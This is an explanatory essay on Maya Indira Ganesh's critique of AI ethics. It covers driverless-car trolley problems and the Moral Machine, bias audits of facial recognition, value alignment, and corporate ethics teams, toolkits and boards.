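# Maya Indira Ganesh's critique of AI ethics

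## Who Maya Indira Ganesh is and what she means by AI ethics

Maya Indira Ganesh researches technology and culture at the University of Cambridge. She criticises AI ethics, the research, teaching, corporate work and policy concerned with the values AI systems should respect and the harms they cause. She argues that companies, institutions and engineers practise it in a way that reduces political questions to technical or managerial ones, for example by turning a question about how people want to share a city's streets into one about how to program a car.

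The driverless car is her main case. In an interview with Dmitry Muravyov, *Irony is an opportunity for ambivalence* (2025), she said that "ethics can't just live inside machines" and that people need to ask how they want to organise their cities and societies.

### Career and main texts

Ganesh came to AI ethics from activism. She told the hosts of The Good Robot, in *Maya Indira Ganesh on the Myth of Autonomy* (2021), that in her twenties she worked in Delhi with feminist collectives and organisations that supported women, children and queer communities facing violence. She then worked with digital-rights groups on security and privacy for human rights defenders, feminist activists and journalists. According to Cambridge's Institute of Continuing Education, she spent close to 15 years in this kind of research and advocacy before entering academia.

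Ganesh learned from feminism to ask who has power over whom. She learned from hackers she met in digital-rights work to ask who designed a device, why it works as it does and who its makers expected to use it. She told The Good Robot that designers do not have the most marginal people in mind. This background helps explain why she looks beyond the wording of an ethical principle to the people who wrote it.

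She moved from India to Germany in 2014 and began a doctorate at Leuphana University in Lüneburg. In June 2021 she submitted her thesis, *The ethical apparatus*, a study of how people came to talk about driverless cars as "ethical" and "autonomous". She defended it in March 2022, and the university published it in 2023. Cambridge hired her to co-design and co-lead a new master's course in AI ethics and society, which she co-directed from October 2021 to July 2024, according to her biography at ai@cam, a Cambridge initiative on AI. She is now an associate director and senior research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge research centre, where she also co-directs a programme on narratives and justice.

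Ganesh criticises a field that she has taught. Her students have included engineers, policymakers and defence department staff. She told Muravyov that the working professionals among them wanted theory in depth but were not academics, and that she wrote her book partly to give them something to read. She has seen how practitioners receive these ideas, but for almost three years her own job also carried a label that she now doubts.

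Ganesh lists her funders at the front of the thesis. Between 2016 and 2020 they included the carmaker Daimler, the Rockefeller Foundation and the Volkswagen Foundation, a research funder separate from the car company. The Volkswagen Foundation funded a project on AI and society at the design university in Karlsruhe, where Ganesh held a research post. Other funders were several universities, the Berggruen Institute in Los Angeles and the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. The support ranged from short consultancy contracts and travel costs to research fellowships. Ganesh gives no amounts, but she writes that all of these funders shaped her opportunities to pursue the work.

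Daimler is the funder most relevant to Ganesh's argument. The company has worked on automated driving since the 1980s, and its futures research group included her in its own studies of the subject. Little in the thesis flatters the car industry, but Ganesh closely examines industry's role in shaping ethics, so readers should know that industry money supported some of her research.

Her argument developed over about a decade. The thesis draws on several earlier pieces, including *Entanglement* (2017), on driverless car crashes, and *The ironies of autonomy* (2020). The second title plays on a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed that factories installed automatic controls because they outperformed human operators, then needed the operators to monitor the controls. Ganesh found the same arrangement in cars on autopilot, whose drivers must be relaxed and alert at once. Connor Wright's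 *Resistance and refusal to algorithmic harms* (2022) summarises a paper she wrote with Emanuel Moss on two responses to harm from algorithms.

Her book *Auto-Correct: The Fantasies and Failures of AI, Ethics, and the Driverless Car* (2024) is a revision of the thesis. The publisher dates it 2024, but readers could buy it only in early 2025. Her Cambridge biography gives March, and ArtEZ Press (2025) announced it on 25 April. Besides the conversations with Muravyov and The Good Robot, she discussed the book's themes in a later, undated interview with Shikha Aleya, titled *Maya Indira Ganesh*.

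### The growth of AI ethics

Ganesh did her doctoral research while AI ethics was growing from a specialist interest into a common activity of companies, universities and governments. Ben Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) traces this growth to a series of scandals. In 2016 ProPublica reported that an algorithm used in American criminal courts mislabelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants. In 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles, and Google's engineers protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Many people in the industry and in universities concluded that engineers lacked ethical training and principles, and began to provide both.

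Published principles were the most common response. In a set of 36 prominent documents, 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. A wider survey by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, which Green cites, found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines worldwide by 2019. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and none from Africa or South America. They shared a few values: transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. One of Microsoft's principles reads, in full, "AI systems should treat all people fairly." Few would object to it, but it doesn't specify what fair treatment means for a particular product or who gets to decide. Starting from a short list of general values and trying to apply them to particular systems is called principle-based ethics.

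Microsoft, Google, Facebook, DeepMind and the police-equipment firm Axon also set up ethics teams or ethics boards to put the principles into practice. Ethics boards are committees that advise or rule on the ethics of a company's products. Some of these bodies were short-lived. Google cancelled its AI ethics council in April 2019 after protests over one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation (The Intercept, 2019). Individual developers could use ethics toolkits, which are checklists, guides or software packages meant to help them find and handle ethical problems in their own products. The Ethical OS Toolkit of 2018, for example, consists of prompts and checklists about a technology's possible future effects. Universities also taught technology ethics, and a shared online list of courses, begun in November 2017, quickly passed 200 entries.

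Ganesh has described AI ethics in two different ways. In the thesis she calls it "a tech industry-led constellation" of measures against harm, some of them performative, which signal concern for safety while companies continue to regulate themselves. In *What Is an Autonomous Vehicle?* (2024), the first chapter of the book, she calls it "a bustling area of inquiry and practice" that spans law, industry, academia and civil society. Her critique depends on which definition is used. The narrow one makes industry the leader of the field, so the claim that industry has captured it becomes true almost by definition. The broad one includes her own course and many of industry's sharpest critics. The broad definition fits the facts better, and her criticisms are easier to test when applied to particular practices within the field.

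### What "ethics" names

AI ethics is hard to define partly because people use the term for several activities. A writer in Public Seminar (2024) argues that this looseness best explains the term's success, because groups with different theories and economic interests could all work under it even though their work did not form a coherent whole. Ganesh tries to separate the meanings near the end of the thesis.

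Philosophers use "ethics" to mean general theories of right action. Utilitarians judge an act by its outcomes, deontologists by rules and duties, and virtue ethicists by the character of the person who acts. Applied technology ethics draws on these theories, and on other disciplines, to examine actual products and professions. Its topics include facial and voice surveillance and computing's energy use. It studies ethics in professional codes, workplace norms and individual decisions.

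Researchers in machine ethics, by contrast, try to program moral decision-making into machines. They have to choose the values and find a way to encode them so that the machine behaves as intended. Value alignment is a closely related effort to make an AI system behave in line with the values of its users or of society. Ganesh treats the two as the same thing in parts of the thesis and as related fields in the book. Lastly, AI ethics includes corporate codes, the principles and boards described above. Critics often accuse the companies behind them of ethics washing, which means using talk of ethics to improve a reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct.

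These meanings are easily confused, and Ganesh thinks the confusion is convenient for people who sell or promote autonomous machines. Calling a person ethical praises their character and judgment, while calling a machine ethical, in the sense used in machine ethics, means that someone has programmed it to return certain outputs. If an engineer intends the second meaning and a reader understands the first, the reader will credit the machine with judgment it does not have. She finds a similar confusion in the debate on driverless cars, where the two dominant ideas of ethics concern selfhood and rules. Together they produce "a self that knows how to act according to the rules", which is close to what people imagine when they hear of an autonomous car.

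### The ethical apparatus

Ganesh calls whatever produces such ideas an "ethical apparatus", and her thesis takes its title from the term. An ethical apparatus is the mix of devices, language, institutions and research that shapes what counts as ethical. She built the concept from the work of Michel Foucault and Karen Barad. Foucault, a French philosopher, used "apparatus" for a mixed set of things (institutions, laws, buildings, scientific statements, moral propositions) and the relations between them. He held that such a set forms in response to an urgent need of its time. Barad, a feminist theorist trained in physics, uses the word in the laboratory sense. In Barad's view, people who measure the world are part of it, and their instruments help to settle what there is to observe. Ganesh uses "apparatus" to mean both the instrument and the wider arrangement around it.

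Ganesh discusses a simple example, the artwork *Ethical Things*, in both the thesis and the book. The designers Simone Rebaudengo and Matthieu Cherubini placed an internet-connected electric fan on a table between two people. Someone enters facts about the pair, such as their weight, religion, gender and level of education, and the fan uses them to choose whom to cool. If these facts aren't enough to decide, the fan sends the question to a low-paid worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who picks a person and gives a brief reason. One worker chose the heavier person, saying that fat people sweat more. The designers meant the results to look ridiculous.

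The dials, the list of personal facts, the distant worker's reason and the word "ethical" in the title together let people describe the direction of a breeze as a moral decision, even though nothing in the fan deliberates. Changing any of these makes the decision look different, and if the fan had only an on/off switch, nobody would speak of ethics.

The driverless car has a much larger apparatus, which for Ganesh includes official measurements. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades cars from 0 to 5, on a scale often drawn as a driver whose hands gradually leave the wheel. California makes companies that test such cars log the miles driven before a human has to take over. Both measures present autonomy as the absence of a driver and leave out the workers around the world who label street images so that the car's software can tell a cyclist from a street light. Ganesh also includes thought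 experiments, computer vision, statistical models and the whole programme of machine ethics, all of which help determine what people mean when they call a car autonomous or ethical.

The concept of an apparatus helps show connections between things that specialists usually study separately, but it is less useful for showing how much each one matters. Ganesh herself says that an apparatus is not a visible assembly of parts that one could map, and a set that includes engineering standards, table fans and newspaper stories has no obvious boundary. This makes it hard to disprove a claim that the apparatus shaped public ideas of ethics. Her more specific claims, about what a given measure or thought experiment leaves out, are easier to check.

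The concept also changes which question Ganesh asks about driverless cars. Most writers on the ethics of these cars take a normative approach, asking which rule the car ought to follow. If the brakes fail near a pedestrian crossing, for example, a utilitarian would steer to save the most lives, while a deontologist might refuse to steer into a bystander however many others that would save. Ganesh instead asks how so many engineers, philosophers and journalists came to picture the ethics of driving as a choice made in the last second before a crash. Tools such as the Moral Machine, an online game about whom a car should spare, helped create this picture. She also asks what it omits, such as the layout of the road, the human test driver and the images that trained the car's vision system.

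A practical drawback of this is that an official deciding whether to license a fleet of test cars will find no rule in her work for how the cars should behave in an emergency. She accepts this because regulators tend to adopt terms already in use. She argues in the thesis that rules for a technology that does not fully exist yet will follow from the language and stories people are creating now, so a mistake about where ethics is located can end up in law.

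At times Ganesh also says what should be done. In the book's first chapter, she argues that values must enter the design office, the machine, the data, and the laws and audits around it. Developers already program large language models not to respond in racist or misogynist ways, and she writes, "We certainly want this." She objects when engineers take a method that may work in a narrow setting and apply it to systems the size of a city, whose inhabitants disagree about what they value.

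## How ethics is narrowed to a technical problem

Ganesh's main example of this narrowing is a philosophers' puzzle that became a data set about whom a driverless car should spare. She sees a similar narrowing when companies correct biased software and when developers try to give language models acceptable values. She documents the driverless car case most fully, partly because she interviewed or wrote to several of the people involved.

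### From thought experiment to online game

Philippa Foot, a philosopher at Oxford, devised the puzzle for a 1967 paper on abortion. She was examining the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause a harm they foresee even though causing it on purpose would be wrong. In one of her examples, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while floodwater rises behind him, and the explorers trapped inside have a stick of dynamite. They might say that they meant only to blast him out of the cave and merely foresaw his death. Few readers will accept this excuse, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with it.

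In another example, the driver of a runaway tram can either carry on and kill five workmen or steer onto a side track and kill one. Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, later developed variations on this case, which philosophers now call the Trolley Problem. In Ganesh's reading, the ethics lay in the debating and reasoning, and she stresses that Foot did not set out to supply answers.

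Other philosophers later adapted the puzzle to driverless cars. Jason Millar, who trained as an engineer, imagined a car carrying a man called Steve towards a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of it. The car can hit the child, or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. Patrick Lin, of California Polytechnic State University, imagined heavy objects sliding off a truck towards the car behind. The car can swerve into a motorcyclist who wears a helmet or into one who doesn't. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, but hitting that rider penalises the one who took more care.

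Lin told Ganesh in an email that he was technically the first to connect the Trolley Problem explicitly with self-driving cars, though he thought the connection fairly obvious. He and Millar both said they only wanted to provoke discussion. Millar hoped engineers would think harder about which moral decisions their designs take over from users.

The puzzle was so popular with journalists that Millar recalled having to share out interview requests with Lin and another researcher, Noah Goodall. It also appeared in TED talks, web comics and television dramas. Millar holds the media mainly responsible for the subject's association with trolley cases. Ganesh gives Lin a larger role because he also advised carmakers and government agencies, and Lin did not dispute this. Her evidence suggests that the press and the scholars depended on each other.

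In June 2016 a group at the MIT Media Lab put a version of the puzzle online as a game called the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported the results in *Nature*.

### What the Moral Machine measured

Players saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it stayed on course or swerved. Each choice killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. The 20 characters included babies, doctors, executives, homeless people, criminals, cats and dogs.

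Of the 13 dilemmas in a session, one was entirely random and the other 12 tested six contrasts twice each: gender, age, fitness, social status, humans against pets, and more lives against fewer. The software also varied whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the people at risk were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories.

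This random variation let them estimate each preference separately, using a statistic called the average marginal component effect. For age, they took the probability that players spared young characters and subtracted the probability that players spared older ones, averaging over everything else that varied, and got 0.49. When a young group faces an older one and only one can live, the two probabilities add up to 1, so a gap of 0.49 means that players spared the young about three times in four (a probability of 0.745, against 0.255 for the old).

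Players also strongly preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. They had a weaker preference for saving executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan than in a largely Latin American group. Awad and colleagues acknowledged that the players were self-selected and did not necessarily represent their countries, and that the scenarios were technologically unrealistic because the car could always identify everyone and predict who would die with certainty.

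### Ganesh's objections

Ganesh first objects to treating such results as ethics. In *Accident Tourist* (2017), an essay for Cyborgology, she described a shift from ethics as values or reasoning to ethics based on "datasets of correct responses". Foot's readers had to work out what they thought and why, whereas Moral Machine players click on a picture without giving a reason. The researchers then turn the clicks into a probability.

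In *Entanglement*, Ganesh (2017) pointed out that crowdsourced data carry the errors, biases and local circumstances of the people who supply them. Collecting a large number of clicks does not solve this problem. She also argued that once engineers treat ethics as a computation inside the driverless car, people will see a failure as a matter of individual morality and pay less attention to the organisations and laws around the car.

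The figure of 0.49 reflects how often a self-selected crowd chose the young, not whether the players would stand by that choice after an argument. But social scientists often measure moral opinion without supposing that a majority settles a moral question, so the objection depends on how people use the number.

There is also evidence that the game's format shaped its results. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the trolley-type set-up. When they revised the set-up, most people wanted cars to treat human lives equally. This illustrates Ganesh's idea of an apparatus in a way that researchers can test.

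She also objected to the game's focus on a single moment, telling The Good Robot that the debate had hinged ethics on "a moment of death". She borrowed the term "necro-ethics" from Grégoire Chamayou, a French theorist of drone warfare, for an ethics of killing well instead of living well. The game offers no way to avoid a death. Its designers left out the option of driving slowly enough to stop because they wanted players to face a hard choice. That is reasonable in an experiment on moral trade-offs, but on a real street, speed limits and road layout help determine whether anyone faces such a choice.

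Ganesh also objects to how much the game leaves out, from image labelling to city planning. She asks how people would think about the ethics of driverless cars if they started with urban space, public infrastructure or energy use. She draws on Heather Roff, a critic of trolley cases, who explained that a car's software makes a sequence of decisions, each based on probabilities about what will happen next, rather than a single either-or decision. A car that slows down near a school lowers the risk to children without ranking anybody's life. Ganesh adds that real crashes have involved failed computer vision and inattentive human drivers.

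Lin partly answers the objection that thought experiments are artificial. He told Ganesh that nobody complains about the artificial conditions in scientific experiments. She replied that science is a collective and accountable enterprise, while a thought experiment is a process of reflection. Lin seems right that artificiality alone is not a defect, since a simple case can isolate one consideration from the rest. But it becomes a problem when people treat the simple case as a picture of the whole subject.

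### The designers' reply

Members of the Moral Machine team have answered their critics in the Behavioral Scientist article *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*. They want experts to know what the public thinks, so they can use it to break a tie or prepare to explain an unpopular rule. They do not think policymakers should turn the players' preferences directly into policy, or that engineers should code them into cars.

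Awad and colleagues' main example is Germany's ethics commission on automated driving. Its 2017 rules prohibited distinctions based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the players' preference for the young. Awad and colleagues warned that officials would have to explain the rule and would face a backlash if a car ever sacrificed children, but they did not say that Germany should change it. *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, by members of the same team, similarly takes no position on whether policy should follow public preferences or try to change them.

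The designers also answer the complaint that trolley crashes almost never happen. When a car passing between a truck and a cyclist gives one of them more room, it shifts a little risk from one party to another. Over millions of miles, these shifts add up. Suppose that conventional cars kill 80 passengers and 20 cyclists. One program would reduce this to 15 passengers and 5 cyclists, and another to 1 passenger and 19 cyclists. Under either program, 20 people would die instead of 100, and somebody has to choose between the two.

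This is a strong argument that some version of the problem is unavoidable, but it doesn't show that the decision belongs inside the car. A legislature could review the casualty figures and debate the two programs in advance, which is closer to the kind of public decision Ganesh wants.

Ganesh claims that the game influenced how people think about ethics. She grants the designers' main point: she told The Good Robot that she was not claiming the 39.6 million answers would shape the design of cars, and she writes in the thesis that no real proposal for these cars is based on them.

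That claim still holds despite the concession, partly because some of the researchers evidently did see the answers as material for building machines. The designers were more ambitious in *Nature*, where they wanted the public to express its preferences to the companies that will design "moral algorithms" and saw a chance to ensure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". Ganesh cites two further papers by researchers connected with the project. One group wanted to crowdsource a "ground truth" for the ethics of these cars, and the other modelled how people resolve moral dilemmas as a step towards a car with human moral values.

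Ganesh also makes the bolder prediction in her book that statistical analysis on a vast scale will replace human ways of resolving moral conflict. The Moral Machine is weak evidence for this, and she herself reports that media interest in the Trolley Problem eventually declined. Her texts treat full autonomy as still to come, but by 2026 companies such as Waymo in the United States and Baidu in China were running driverless taxis in limited areas, even though no one had settled the Trolley Problem. The evidence better supports the smaller claim that for several years the puzzle drew public attention away from more pressing questions about these cars.

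### Correcting biased software

The Moral Machine assumes that a car can tell a doctor from a thief. Ganesh asks how detailed a profile of each person the software would need to make such judgments, and what happens to people it fails to recognise at all. Software companies were already selling products that worked much better on some faces than on others.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph in *Gender Shades* (2018). They assembled 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and sorted them by gender and skin type. The programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Reporting only overall accuracy would have hidden most of this difference.

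Microsoft and IBM promised more accurate software. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test, they found that all three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. In 2020 Carly Kind, then director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, described work of this sort as part of a "second wave" of ethical AI. In her account, philosophers led the first wave, which was concerned with principles, and computer scientists led the second, which looked for technical fixes, meaning changes to data or code offered as the answer to a social or political problem.

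Ganesh sees the same narrowing in work on algorithmic fairness as in machine ethics. She writes in the thesis that fairness researchers reframed "ethics" as "bias". She credits them with recognising that discrimination in society enters technical systems, but notes that computer scientists and their methods remain at the centre of the response. She also objects that accurate recognition can still serve surveillance. If the police use cameras to identify people at a protest, equal error rates mean that they can identify everyone there equally well, even though the protesters may prefer not to be identified correctly.

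The case for correcting software is at least as strong where people already have to live with it. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, after a face recognition program wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. A more accurate program might have spared him the arrest, whatever one thinks of police cameras. The argument is even stronger for a driverless car's vision system, because pedestrians want the car to detect them. Companies can also fix an error rate in months, while legislation may take years or never pass.

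Correcting a system's errors need not replace political action either. Buolamwini used the audit's findings to argue before the US Congress in 2019 for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition. Ganesh's objection therefore applies mainly to companies that treat better accuracy as sufficient. People need to ask what a system is for before they improve it, and some uses will justify improving it.

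### From machine ethics to language models

Researchers in machine ethics can write a machine's values as rules in advance, or have the machine infer them from examples of what people do and say. Many proposals do both. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, studied 37 common types of road accident and derived rules from them, such as safe distances between cars. Ganesh calls the attention to detail startling, but asks what falls outside the 37 types. Other researchers proposed "ethics bots" that would watch how people set their home thermostats, infer for instance that they care about saving energy, and eventually apply such preferences to driving. Ganesh worries about the monitoring this requires. She accepts that the approach could work for a heating system but doubts that it could work for a city.

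A car might instead let its owner choose. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim, whose work Ganesh discusses, suggested that manufacturers could offer customers a "moral navigation system", rather like a menu of privacy settings. Simone Rebaudengo and Matthieu Cherubini, who made the ethical fan in *Ethical Things*, imagined that ethics could become a feature of a car that people buy, change and buy again according to taste, like its colour. But if every owner picks the setting that protects the owner, people outside the car bear the risk. A single compulsory setting would avoid this, but it is hard to see which one everybody would accept.

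Ganesh extends her doubts about scale to value alignment in large language models, though she welcomes efforts to stop these models giving racist or misogynist answers. Her example of failure is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of Black Nazis and a female pope. Google had tried to counteract bias by making Gemini's images of people more diverse, but took too little account of historical context. The example shows that a fix can go wrong, but it hardly shows that Google should have left the original bias alone.

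Developers cannot avoid the question of values by leaving a model to absorb whatever people say. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from hateful speech online and began to repeat it. Not all alignment researchers treat the choice of values as a technical matter. In the thesis, Ganesh discusses a 2020 paper by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, which considers several fair ways to choose values for AI. One is to look for principles that people with different beliefs already share, such as human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A third is to combine many people's preferences into one. Ganesh doubts that anyone can reason from no place in society, and asks who would decide whose preferences count. These are fair questions, but Gabriel had already begun to discuss the choice of values as a political matter.

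Her criticism also does not apply to part of alignment research. Developers need a way to make a model act reliably on any set of values, good or bad, and that is an engineering problem even if everyone agrees about the values. Her doubts apply to the choice of values, and they are strongest when one company chooses for users in many countries. Members of a household can argue about how to set their thermostat, but most users of a language model have no comparable say in how it should behave.

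## How company ethics takes the place of outside rules

The developer of a language model decides which values to write down, and Ganesh sees the same pattern throughout corporate AI ethics. Companies publish their own principles and appoint their own reviewers, which she thinks shields them from laws and regulators that could hold them to account.

### The argument and where it comes from

Near the end of her thesis, Ganesh briefly argues that writing ethics statements gives more power to the people who write them, who are often technologists building AI or working inside government. A company that defines fairness as equal error rates, for instance, has decided what its engineers will measure without asking whether anyone should use the product. The statements are also a form of self-regulation, since the company sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. Inside the company, ethics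 can turn into paperwork. Four years after she submitted the thesis, Ganesh told Muravyov that ethics had become "corporate self-regulation theater" and that companies discard it when it is inconvenient.

Ganesh credits other writers with much of this. She takes the charge of ethics washing from Ben Wagner, a technology policy researcher, who told the Press Herald in 2019 that an ethics board is not enough without an institutional framework for accountability. Her claim about self-regulation comes from Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame wrote in The Intercept that governments can leave a new technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or even ban its use. Ochigame argued that the industry accepts the first two options and uses talk of ethics to resist the third.

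The point about paperwork comes from *Owning Ethics*, an interview study by Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019). Emanuel Moss later wrote with Ganesh about responses to algorithmic harm. The remark that companies drop ethics when it is inconvenient is Ganesh's own, but she named no company as an example.

Ganesh's main contribution is to connect company ethics with machine ethics, because the maker stays in control in both. A company with an ethics policy reviews its own conduct, and a car with built-in ethics is supposed to do the same. She fears that autonomous technologies will "become their own regulators". Neither approach gives power to outsiders, such as safety inspectors or injured pedestrians.

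Ganesh illustrates the lack of outside accountability with a crash in Tempe, Arizona. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road there. The car's software failed to identify her correctly, and the test driver was not watching the road. Prosecutors charged the driver and decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Ganesh points out that neither the company nor the state, which had allowed testing with few safeguards, had to answer for the death. A stricter state law on testing, unlike better principles at Uber, might have changed whom prosecutors could charge.

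Ganesh and her Cambridge colleague Rune Nyrup put the conclusion more bluntly in *Cultural Work in ‘AI Ethics and Society’ Pedagogy* (2022), writing that AI ethics is "largely business ethics, and a means to advance AI with minimal oversight". The claim that company ethics takes the place of law is the hardest part of this to prove, because nobody can observe which laws legislatures would have passed without it. It is easier to check who writes the principles, how much power a company's ethics staff have, and whether companies keep their promises.

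### Who gets to define ethics

Companies did not write most of the published principles. In the 2019 survey by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, companies produced 19 of the 84 documents and government agencies produced 18. The rest came from universities, international organisations, professional societies and others. These numbers would count against Ganesh's claim if it were only about authorship.

Ganesh's claim is also about influence, which is harder to measure. According to Wright's summary of the paper by Ganesh and Moss, Silicon Valley investment turned fairness and ethics from ideas about a good life into parts of AI development. The industry then became the final judge of ethical disputes in a field that had once involved governments and activist groups, and people began to ask how an algorithm was unfair instead of why anyone had installed it.

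Technology companies also fund their potential critics. In March 2019 Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million programme on fairness in AI with the US National Science Foundation, as The Intercept reported. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen describes a "virtue economy" in which large technology companies are the buyers and university ethics labs the suppliers. A footnote in Ganesh's thesis mentions consultancies that sell advice on AI ethics and bias. None of this shows that a particular scholar changed a conclusion to please a funder, and Ganesh herself wrote critically about driverless cars after taking money from Daimler. Funding can still affect which questions even independent researchers have time to study, for instance when a company pays for research on fairness metrics.

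The absence of Africa and South America from the survey supports her more clearly, and the writer in Public Seminar notes that the ethical theories behind the field are mostly Western. Ganesh and Nyrup list supposedly universal values, including those in "universal" declarations of human rights, among the difficulties of teaching AI ethics in a culturally plural world. However, a principle that claims too much universality can still help an employee argue against a sale. Metcalf and colleagues met a woman in charge of ethics at a software company who had turned the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into a practical guide for rejecting problematic clients.

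More governments have taken part since then. In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and in 2024 the African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy. This wider participation partly answers the complaint about geography, but it does less for people governments rarely consult, such as workers who label images for driverless cars. UNESCO also can't fine a company that ignores its recommendation.

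Enforcing ethics principles is a separate problem from deciding who writes them. Munn (2022) argues in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, which Ganesh and Nyrup cite, that the principles are too vague or contested to apply, that the industry largely ignores ethics, and that nothing happens to those who break the principles. Companies have tried to address the vagueness with toolkits and the lack of follow-through with ethics teams and boards.

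### Toolkits

Richmond Wong, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues examined 27 AI ethics toolkits in a study published in 2023. They read the documents closely to identify the toolkits' intended users and the work those users were supposed to do. Most toolkits treated ethics as technical work for individual engineers and data scientists. Many included instructions for these workers to consult the people their product would affect, but little guidance on how to do it. They contained even less guidance for workers whose managers refused to delay a launch.

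Wong (2025) found in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* that researchers who design tools for technology workers still usually leave out the politics of organisations and governance. Wong wants them to work on the processes around the tools as well, since those processes determine what a worker can do with a tool.

A case that Wright takes from Ganesh and Moss illustrates the limits of a toolkit. Starbucks scheduled shifts automatically with a program called Kronos, which gave a single mother an 8 a.m. shift. She had to get up at 5 for a three-hour journey to childcare and then to work. A checklist might have prompted a developer to add a setting for childcare, but it could not have made Starbucks use that setting or produced affordable housing nearby. Outside rules have dealt with part of the problem. Since 2017, for example, Seattle has required large retail and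 food companies to give workers their schedules two weeks ahead.

The study of 27 toolkits supports Ganesh's view that companies narrow ethics when they make it a task for engineers. But Wong and colleagues read the toolkits without watching people use them, so a good team may get more from a toolkit than its text suggests. Ganesh's thesis cites research by Katie Shilton, who found that a laboratory building an app with privacy risks included values in the design when it set aside time and money to discuss them. A checklist can serve as the agenda for such a discussion if an employer is willing to pay for the time.

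### Ethics teams

Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people for their 2019 study. Most were formally responsible for ethics, and all worked or had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and a headquarters or large office in California. They had trouble getting ethics into annual staff reviews, which rewarded revenue, product launches and clicks. One said that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Another thought of ethics as whatever lies outside regulation, and said the lack of regulation made the work logistically easier.

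That last remark is close to what Ganesh suspects, because it treats company ethics as a substitute for possible laws. Metcalf and colleagues are more cautious about where this leads. They found people who sincerely wanted to change their companies, including one who spent much of her paid time criticising the industry, but they worried that the industry's existing habits would absorb this work. One habit, as Moss explained at an event reported in Stanford HAI's *Inescapable Logics and Unresolvable Tensions*, is to assume that ethical problems come from imperfect technology and therefore need better technology.

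Two later interview studies found similar obstacles. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues examined what happens after a company announces its values. They studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and to measure ethics where managers reward measurable results. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Raising problems was personally risky, especially for workers from marginalised groups.

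For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 professionals working on AI ethics in industry. The interviewees rarely had authority over a product, so they had to persuade the teams that did. They made progress by presenting ethics as quality control or as preparation for regulation. This worked for problems that could embarrass the company or put it in breach of the law, but it left little room to ask whether a product was wrong for some other reason.

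This result complicates the claim that company ethics takes the place of law, because the ethics staff had more influence when product teams expected a law. Outside rules and inside staff can therefore strengthen each other. The result also means that the staff are weakest on questions that no regulator has taken up, which is where Ganesh most wants ethics to matter. All three studies relied on interviews with ethics workers, and none measured how many products changed because of their work.

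Companies can also remove the people who do this work. *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024) notes that Google dismissed Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, and that Microsoft laid off one of its ethics teams in 2023. Microsoft said it had moved the work into its product teams. OpenAI likewise called the disbanding of its mission alignment team in February 2026 a routine reorganisation. Moving specialists closer to products may help them, since distance from the product was one of the complaints in the interviews, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

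Ganesh's own teaching provides a more hopeful case. A student on her Cambridge course who worked at a large British retail bank wrote an essay about algorithmic nudges, automated prompts that steer customers' choices. Ganesh and Nyrup write that the student took the essay to colleagues in data protection and began looking for ways around the small advertising budget that had made the bank rely on nudges. They add that few resources support people like this. The case shows that individuals do real work under the name of AI ethics, even when the budget limits what they can change.

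### Ethics boards

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council to advise on problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Nine days later it dissolved the council, as Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade recount in *How Can We Know if You are Serious* (2025). Google had chosen the eight members itself and planned four meetings for that year. The council never gave any advice, so nobody can judge whether its advice would have been good or whether Google would have followed it. The episode does show that Google held the power to create the council and abolish it at will, though it abolished it under pressure from its own employees and outside critics.

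A better test is Axon, the police-equipment firm, whose ethics board operated for several years. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition in police body cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 a majority of the board opposed a trial of drones armed with Tasers. After a school shooting in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones anyway. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project. The board influenced Axon's decisions without a formal veto, but in 2022 members had to resign to do so.

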